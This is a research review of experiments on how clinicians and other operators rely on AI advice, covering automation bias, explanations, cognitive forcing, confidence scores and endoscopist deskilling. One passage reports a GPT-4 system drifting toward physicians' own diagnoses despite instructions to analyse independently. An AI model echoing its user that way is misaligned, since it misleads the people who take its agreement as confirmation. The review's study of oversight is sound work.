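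Radiologists with heatmaps followed correct AI assessments more often than those without (82.1% against 72.4%), but they overruled wrong ones slightly less often (50.8% against 57.7%). The AI was wrong about only five X-rays, so the second difference might be chance. At Siemens, however, workers became better at both. One likely reason is that workers can compare a circuit board with a reference picture, which radiologists don't have for a chest. A radiologist still has to decide whether a highlighted shadow is a lesion, and the highlighting may make it look more like one.

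More agreement with the AI improves results whenever the AI is usually right:

change in correct decisions = (share of advice that is right × rise in acceptance of right advice) − (share that is wrong × rise in acceptance of wrong advice)

For the radiologists this is 0.9 × 9.7 − 0.1 × 6.9, a gain of about 8 percentage points in ordinary accuracy. An explanation that contained no information but made people 8 points more likely to accept any advice would still produce a gain of 6.4 points with an AI that is right 90% of the time. It would produce no gain with an AI that is right half the time, and it would reduce accuracy with a worse one. An improvement in average accuracy therefore does not by itself show that an explanation helps people judge the advice. Researchers have to report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately.

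Surveys of trust are even less informative. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, had a language model write explanations of heatmaps and other charts, and showed the charts to 128 people with and without the text. Feuerriegel also worked on the Siemens experiment, and one scenario used heatmaps of circuit-board defects. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust in the AI by 0.26 points. The experiment did not measure whether the text improved their decisions. Clear text may help people read a confusing chart, but it can also make a misplaced heatmap seem as convincing as a correct one.

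Wrong descriptions can mislead inspectors. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for visual defects in video games with the help of an AI that described the images. They found more defects with the AI, but their accuracy fell significantly when it described an image incorrectly. Giving testers detailed knowledge for the task along with the AI reduced some of the harm, probably because they could check the descriptions against that knowledge.

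### Testing explanations before using them

Experts don't always get the full benefit of explainable AI. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied specialists who marked brief arousals in sleep recordings. The median specialist gained about 46% of the improvement the AI offered, and individuals ranged from 10% to 78%. At least one relied on the AI too much and accepted false positives. The specialists typically didn't beat the AI alone at identifying individual arousals, but they often beat it on clinically important counts when they used the explained AI as a quality check.

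Because people differ this much, a factory would do well to run its own test before paying for explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a suitable procedure. Participants solve a visual puzzle alone, then see the AI's answer, and then see a heatmap or a written rationale, with a chance to change their own answer each time. This lets researchers separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's answer. However, answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, so people may rely on the AI less in the test than on the production line.

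A factory could run this procedure on old photographs of boards whose condition it knows. The set should include boards that the software scored wrongly, and some with a correct score but a misplaced heatmap. The software scored only five of Siemens's 200 photographs wrongly, which is too few to judge an individual inspector. With 50 such errors, a manager could see whether the heatmap helps that person catch the software's mistakes or only makes them agree with the software more often.

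## Experiments on calibrating doctors' trust in AI advice

Medical researchers have given doctors AI advice with known errors and counted how many of those errors the doctors followed. Some of these experiments also test remedies, such as making doctors commit to an answer before they see the advice, or showing them how likely the advice is to be right.

### Wrong ratings on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that was supposedly suggested by an AI but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

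| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study. These radiologists still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

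The fall from 80% to 20% overstates the harm, because wrong suggestions lowered the second figure but correct ones probably also raised the first. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment has no baseline. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40 and that no patient's care depended on the answers in the experiment.

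The radiologists also rejected good advice. The fake AI was right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. If the percentages in the table apply to those 40, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% correctly and the very experienced ones about 71%, so the inexperienced ones would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that does have a baseline. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, but the results, like those of the mammogram study, suggest that experience gives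 some protection.

Those are errors of commission. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of errors of omission, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI failed to mark was 71% without AI and 39% with it. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general difficulty with judging advice.

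### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

Learning more about AI might help doctors resist its bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to read recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half were offered the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

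About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians with the original advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the altered advice.

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered the average score by about 28 points in the cases that contained them.

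Twenty hours of training did not make the physicians in this trial immune to ChatGPT's mistakes, but it may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also can't show whether the physicians would have been better off without ChatGPT, because none of them worked without it. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but the trial tests how physicians respond to a mistake, and a system that is seldom wrong gives them less practice at handling mistakes.

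### A heart-sound system that stops working

The physicians in Qazi's study had to find errors in individual cases. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) examined whether doctors would notice that a whole system had become unreliable.

The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were residents (doctors still in supervised training) and 11 were experienced physicians. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something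 had broken.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes operators think before accepting advice. It also let the researchers measure how well participants did unaided.

Average final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Unaided accuracy did not fall significantly, so fatigue and harder recordings are unlikely explanations. In the second and third blocks, participants did better than the failing AI but worse than people did unaided. They caught some of its errors and adopted others.

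Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed.

Answering first showed no sign of the benefit that the researchers had predicted. In the last block, people who had answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI's answer straight away. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, a gap this large in one block could be chance, so the result doesn't establish that making people answer first does harm.

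### Why doctors doubted themselves

Participants who answered first became less confident in their initial answers, although those answers were no less accurate. The drop in confidence was significant by the third block, while trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt their own judgement before they doubted the AI.

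Given what they had been told, this was quite reasonable. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that the two make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, one of them must be wrong:

odds that the AI is right = (0.96 × 0.20) / (0.04 × 0.80) = 6 to 1

The doctor should therefore defer to the AI. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50%, however, the same calculation gives odds of 4 to 1 that the doctor is right. How the doctor should respond to a disagreement depends on the AI's current accuracy, which the doctor can judge mainly from how often the two disagree.

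| AI accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten recordings |
|---|---|
| 96% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 0% | 8.0 |

A change from two or three disagreements to four or five is easy to miss in ten recordings. Eight should be obvious, but the count still doesn't show whether the doctor or the system is wrong. A doctor who starts disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system can conclude that the system has broken, or that these recordings are difficult and the system is reading them better than the doctor is. The published procedure gave participants no correct answers during the task that could have shown which explanation was right.

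The finding about confidence is tentative, however. Across both groups, confidence after seeing the AI's answer fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and trust fell by about the same amount, from 3.40 to 3.03. Trust ratings varied about twice as much between participants as confidence ratings did, and were collected only after every fifth recording. A fall in trust would therefore take longer to become statistically significant, even if both fell at the same speed.

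Losing confidence after disagreeing with a faulty system could still do harm, because doctors may then rely on it more. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were more confident when working alone relied less on AI. AI can also make doctors too confident. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents sometimes changed how sure they were without changing their rating, mainly, they said, because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

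The experiment has other limits. The AI failed much faster than most real systems would, though a slower failure would probably be even harder to notice. It also always failed in the same order, and participants had no patient to examine. The mismatched pictures appeared only when the AI was always wrong, so nobody can separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of the constant errors.

### Detecting a failing system

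Doctors see one patient at a time, so they can't easily judge a system's overall performance. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

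Schlicker and colleagues therefore argue that hospitals and developers should monitor these systems. A hospital could count disagreements across all its doctors. If the AI's accuracy slips from 96% to 85%, then under the same assumptions as before, a doctor who hears ten recordings will disagree with it about three times instead of two. At a hospital that processes 1,000 recordings a week, disagreements will rise from about 224 to 290. Chance alone would seldom move that number by more than 26.

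For this to work, the hospital needs to know what doctors thought before they saw the AI's answer, because many of them will change their answers to match it. This may be a better reason to make doctors answer first than any effect on their decisions. They needn't do so in every case, since independent answers on one recording in ten would still reveal a large failure within a few weeks.

The hospital also has to work out what changed. If one doctor starts disagreeing with the software more often, the cause is probably that doctor, but if all of them do, it is probably the software, the equipment or the mix of patients. Running a fixed set of recordings with known diagnoses through the software every night would help to separate these causes. It would catch a bad software update but not a faulty batch of electronic stethoscopes, because the test recordings don't pass through them.

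### Evidence for making people think first

Much of the enthusiasm for cognitive forcing comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In this experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

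Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The table shows how often people picked out the right ingredient. The last row is a rough calculation from the other two.

| Questions | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
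|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | About 40% | About 72% | About 67% |

Forcing clearly reduced automation bias. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 48% of the time instead of 64%. But they were still right much less often on those questions than people with no AI, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Forcing seems to have lowered accuracy by about five points on the questions where the AI was right, which were three times as common.

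The choice between forcing and immediate suggestions depends on how accurate the AI is. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, about 66% would answer correctly with immediate suggestions and 63% with forcing. Forcing is therefore more attractive when the AI is less accurate, or when following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs did particularly badly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need forcing most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that most reduce over-reliance are often ones people find frustrating or cumbersome.

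One possible reason for the mixed results is that thinking harder helps only when a second look can reveal something new. A person who looks again at a photograph of a meal can see the rice that the AI overlooked, but a doctor who replays a faint heart murmur may be no more certain the second time. As with the heatmaps on circuit boards, advice is easier to judge when the operator can check it directly.

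Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if physicians see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own answers. The trial included 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to work with them. One group read the AI's analysis before answering. The other group wrote down their answers, pasted them into the system with the case, and then read its analysis. The AI-first group scored 85%. The other group scored 75% on their first answers and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

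Unlike Schlicker's heart-sound system, this AI gave good advice. It averaged 87% by itself, so a design that made physicians more independent of it could do little to help. The trial is therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of answering first than about protection from errors.

In the same study, the AI drifted towards the physician's answer after seeing it, despite instructions to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them first, and 3% when it had not. A physician may mistake this agreement for confirmation when it partly reflects their own answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) also reports that clinicians' input can make AI recommendations better or worse. Software that asks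 for the doctor's answer first should withhold it from the AI until the AI has given its own.

### What a confidence score should mean

Cognitive forcing requires the same extra effort from doctors in every case. A confidence score could show them where that effort is worthwhile. According to RSNA, Dratsch proposed such scores as one of the safeguards after the mammogram study.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, the system should be right in 80% of the cases it marks 80%. In this invented example, an AI with calibrated scores advises on 100 cases, and a doctor working alone would get 70% right at every level of AI confidence.

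| Confidence shown | Cases | AI right | Doctor alone right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 57 | 42 |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 21 |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| All | 100 | 85 | 70 |

A doctor who knows only that the AI is right 85% of the time should follow it every time and will get 85 of 100 cases right, because overall accuracy doesn't show which 15 recommendations are wrong. A doctor who sees the scores can follow the first 90 recommendations and use their own judgement on the last ten, which gets 57 + 24 + 7 = 88 cases right.

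That works only if the doctor is better than the AI where the AI is weak. If the last ten cases are difficult for everyone and the doctor would also get four right, rejecting the AI's advice gains nothing. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) concerns an AI that gave good advice overall but did worse in complex cases. Physicians who treated those cases on paper without its advice chose the best option only 47% of the time. In such cases, a low score is a reason to get another test or ask a specialist, since the doctor's own first guess may be no better than the AI's.

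A useful confidence score has to be calibrated and also separate strong recommendations from weak ones. An AI that marked every case 85% would be perfectly calibrated in this example, but doctors would learn no more from its score than from the overall accuracy.

The AI's confidence score also has to be accurate for the hospital's own patients. A hospital can check this by collecting cases where the AI reported 80% confidence and counting how many it got right. With 100 such cases, even if the score is accurate, the number correct could easily fall anywhere from 72 to 88 by chance. If the system fails, its confidence score may be wrong too, because both may depend on the same faulty input.

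People also have to use the score. One group in the meal experiment saw a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure, but did not do significantly better across all the questions than people who saw only an explanation. Expressing doubt through a list of possible diagnoses can backfire. According to HealthManagement.org's *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, which summarises a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists were more likely to follow a language model's wrong suggestions when it gave them such a list. They made better diagnoses when it gave step-by-step reasoning.

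### Ratings from other models

After their planted-error trial, Qazi and colleagues tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians evaluated six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a percentage rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

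Three language models rated each recommendation, and the software averaged their ratings. According to the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial, a red light means the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange means it is above that but below 100%, and green means all three models are fully confident. One low rating can be enough to turn the light red. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 92% and 70% would give a red light because they average about 86%.

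Physicians in the second group saw both the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case rating, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The case-by-case rating is the more likely cause, because the accuracy figure was the same for right and wrong recommendations. But the accuracy figure might have made physicians more suspicious of the recommendations in general, which could also have helped in this trial.

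Suppose a doctor working alone gets 70% of cases right, and the display makes them ignore an extra 20 of every 100 recommendations, chosen at random.

| | Half the advice is wrong, as in the trial | One in ten recommendations is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations ignored | 10, so 7 more cases right | 2, so 1.4 more cases right |
| Right recommendations ignored | 10, so 3 fewer cases right | 18, so 5.4 fewer cases right |
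| Net effect per 100 cases | 4 more right | 4 fewer right |

A display that only made physicians more suspicious could raise scores in the trial and lower them in a hospital. To rule this out, researchers could randomly assign physicians to see neither cue, only the first, only the second, or both, and report the results for right and wrong advice separately. They should also use a more realistic share of errors.

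A bigger worry is that all the models could make the same mistake. Suppose each of the three misses 20% of wrong recommendations. If their failures are independent, all three will miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of them, or 8 in every 1,000. But suppose 150 of the 1,000 errors come from a misconception that all three models picked up from similar training material. Each model could still miss 200 errors, so it would look no worse when tested alone, but at least 150 wrong recommendations would now get past all three. Some might even get a green light, which would make them more convincing than if no light were shown.

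The trial could easily have understated this risk. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which also gave the advice. Researchers had planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was checking mistakes it hadn't made. It might be much worse at spotting its own, since whatever led it to the wrong diagnosis could also make that diagnosis look right. A better test would collect the model's natural errors and count how many get a red light. A hospital could replace GPT-5.1 with a rater from a different developer, although that would not remove misconceptions that all the developers' models share.

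### When doctors reject good advice

Under-reliance was common in these experiments too. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI got nine out of ten answers right and participants averaged about eight, so on average they must have rejected about one or two of the AI's correct answers.

A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, found a larger gap between physicians using AI and the AI alone. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 74% with ordinary references and 76% when physicians also had GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or they may have asked GPT-4 poor questions, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

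Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial, and their physicians scored much closer to the AI. Their system prompted physicians to enter the whole case, compared their reasoning with its own, and listed the differences. This suggests that a better design can reduce under-reliance, although their physicians also had more experience with AI (8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial).

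Outside medicine, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer.

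In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups supposedly rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them more willing to accept good advice.

The figures for rejected advice are probably far too high. The researchers counted people as rejecting correct advice if they didn't switch to it. The cadets' analysis includes 516 trials, close to the roughly 524 easy rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice. It therefore seems to include trials where the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. To measure under-reliance, the researchers would need to count only the trials where the cadet was initially wrong and the AI was right.

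The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is more believable, and it remained after adjustment for skill at the task. But the cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, so West Point's training may not have caused the difference.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% versus 4.6%), while the public hardly responded to the description. The researchers had assigned the descriptions at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right, although paying attention to testing is sensible in general. Like the 96% in the heart-sound experiment, the description changed how people used the advice but wasn't a reliable guide to its quality.

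## Polyp detection in colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

The experiments on doctors' trust in AI were too short for the doctors' own skills to change. Bainbridge warned that skills fade when a machine does the work. Some of the best evidence on whether this happens with AI comes from colonoscopy, where clinics record what each doctor finds and can switch the AI off.

### How the aid works

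A colonoscopy is an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor, called an endoscopist, pushes the tube to the far end of the bowel, then slowly pulls the tube back while inspecting the lining for small growths called polyps. The endoscopist looks especially for adenomas, the kind of polyp that can turn into cancer unless it is removed.

The camera produces 25 to 30 images a second, and a polyp may be recognisable in only a few of them. A detection aid runs the live video through a neural network and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and some aids also make a sound. The endoscopist still decides whether the box marks a polyp and whether to remove it.

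Ten minutes of inspection produce at least 15,000 images, so a detection aid that wrongly flagged one image in 1,000 would show at least 15 false boxes. These false alarms may tire endoscopists. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analyses 1,700 procedures in Montreal. With the aid, endoscopists found adenomas in 49.9% of patients in their first three procedures of the day and 39.9% in later ones. Without it, the figure stayed at about 40% all day.

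The aid can mark only what the camera shows. If a polyp is behind a fold, the endoscopist has to move the camera to find it.

### Why the detection rate matters

The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that endoscopists miss 10% to 20% of adenomas, and that each percentage-point increase in the detection rate is associated with a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer after the examination. If that relationship held exactly, a six-point fall in the detection rate would raise the risk by about 20%.

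AI aids raise the adenoma detection rate in most trials. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 44.7% with an aid and 36.7% without. But the extra adenomas are mostly tiny. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT-Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) describes two trials in people with a positive stool test, in which aids did not increase the detection of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer.

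The 3% figure may not apply to detection gains from an aid. Endoscopists with high detection rates probably prevent more cancers because they inspect the whole bowel carefully, and software that points out more tiny polyps may not have the same effect. No randomised trial has yet shown that aids reduce bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

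### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid for polyp detection in late 2021 for a randomised trial called ACCEPT. The aid was then on for some days and off for others, and endoscopists could see which. The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the aid was introduced with 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after its introduction, to give people time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

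The endoscopists' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

Other things changed besides the aid. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without the aid. Busier endoscopists may have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The adjustment for age only separated people under 60 from everyone else, and Zhou notes that it is unclear whether all the later unaided patients had been randomly assigned.

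The detection rate on days when the aid was on was 25.3%, lower than before the centres had an aid, which also suggests another cause. If the aid had raised detection by a fifth, as in the meta-analysis, the rate should have been about 34%. Perhaps the endoscopists had become less careful even with the aid on, or perhaps the aid didn't help much at these centres. But a heavier workload or different patients would also have lowered detection, whether the aid was on or off.

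The fall varied greatly between centres.

| Centre | Unaided detection before | Unaided detection after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | 8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | 3.8 |

Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could be regression to the mean, since a centre with an unusually good autumn will tend to do worse in winter. Regression to the mean would explain the differences between centres better than it would explain the overall fall. If centre 3 is excluded, the overall fall is 4.5 points, which could be due to chance (p is about 0.08).

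The endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas per procedure after the aid arrived as before (0.063 and 0.062), so they may have missed mainly the less dangerous adenomas. But there were only about 90 advanced adenomas, too few to rule out a moderate fall. Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis treats a single before-and-after study as a signal that needs further research, which seems right for this one.

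### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through three phases: before, while and after using an AI aid. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Six endoscopists were experienced (more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies) and seven were inexperienced (between 100 and 1,000). Together they did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

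| Endoscopists | Before the aid | With the aid | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

With the aid, detection improved significantly only among the inexperienced endoscopists. After the aid was removed, neither group's detection differed significantly from its starting level.

The figure of 36.3% mostly reflects which endoscopists did the procedures, rather than a lasting gain. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase, and they had the lowest detection rates at the start. If all seven had kept their original rates, the group's average would still have risen to 35.8%.

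No change could be a bad result for trainees, because they might have improved without an aid in the roughly 17 months, on average, between the first and last phases. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies. The trial had no group that trained without the aid, so it can't show whether the aid limited trainees' improvement.

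### Do the two studies disagree?

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | At least one adenoma of any size, or a cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, as estimated by the endoscopist |
| Patients | Diagnostic colonoscopies, excluding inflammatory bowel disease | Routine colonoscopies, 13% for inflammatory bowel disease |
| Later unaided procedures | On days when the aid was off, between days when it was on | After the endoscopists had stopped using the aid |
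| Exposure to the aid | About three months, with roughly 40 aided procedures per endoscopist in the data | A separate phase, with roughly 130 aided procedures per endoscopist |
| Odds ratio for experienced endoscopists, after against before | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The confidence intervals of the two results overlap, and a rough test of the difference between their odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07. A fall of three or four points among experienced endoscopists would be compatible with both results.

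The Norwegian trial could easily have missed a fall of that size. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each experience group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. The standard formula gives nearly 1,400 per phase for that chance, which the trial reached only by combining the two groups. With its actual numbers, the trial had about a 90% chance of detecting a six-point fall among experienced endoscopists, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a three-point fall. These estimates are slightly too high because they don't account for differences between endoscopists.

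The difference in outcome measures could also explain part of the gap. If endoscopists who have used an aid overlook more tiny adenomas but still find the larger ones, detection will fall on the Polish measure and hardly change on the Norwegian one. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation.

Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish endoscopists were still using the aid on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect may therefore wear off once the aid is removed, but nobody measured the Polish endoscopists again after it had been removed permanently.

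A third study is more reassuring about long-term use. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists for three years at a Japanese hospital where half of the examination rooms had detection aids. Unaided detection did not decline, and it improved among those who had started with high rates. However, the study covered only one hospital, it did not randomise patients, and the team included developers of the aid, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* acknowledges.

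A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that endoscopists found more large adenomas without the aid, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It attributes this to the aid's boxes distracting endoscopists with trivial polyps. The patients in the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, but the letter is a good reason not to judge skill or safety by the adenoma detection rate alone.

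### A trial that could settle the matter

Most trials of detection aids can't test whether using the aid weakens endoscopists' unaided skill, because they randomise patients and let the same endoscopists treat both groups. If it does, such a trial will also exaggerate the aid's benefit. In Poland, the aid seemed to add 2.9 percentage points to the detection rate compared with unaided procedures in the same months, but the rate with the aid was 3.1 points lower than before its introduction.

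Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which participants work under both conditions. But an endoscopist who has used the aid can't go back to never having used it. A cleaner design would randomly assign endoscopists at the same clinics to work with or without the aid for a year. Both groups would work unaided for one week a month during that year, and for three months after it. Any changes in workload or patients would affect both groups alike.

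To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, the trial would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group. Detecting a fall half as large would take about 3,400 in each group. In practice, the trial would need more because some endoscopists find far more adenomas than others. The researchers should also record inspection times and count large adenomas separately.

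### Losing a skill, never learning it, or relaxing

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports an American survey in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. This worry covers at least three effects, which need different remedies.

| Effect | What happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | A person who could do the task gets worse through lack of practice | Performance stays low after the aid has gone, until the person practises again |
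| Never learning it | A beginner doesn't learn because the machine does the work | Beginners who trained with the aid do worse unaided than those who trained without it |
| Relaxing | A person keeps the skill but makes less effort because they expect help | Performance recovers once the person stops expecting help |

The fall in unaided detection in the Polish study is hard to explain as a loss of skill. Endoscopists with decades of experience would have had to lose the skill within about three months, while still doing almost half of their procedures unaided. The Norwegian endoscopists each did roughly three times as many aided procedures and showed no significant fall.

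A more plausible explanation is that the endoscopists relaxed. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had an aid, and another in which people reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support. But the Polish endoscopists knew when the aid was off, so they can't have been waiting for its boxes on those days. They would need to have kept a habit of searching less, which neither study measured.

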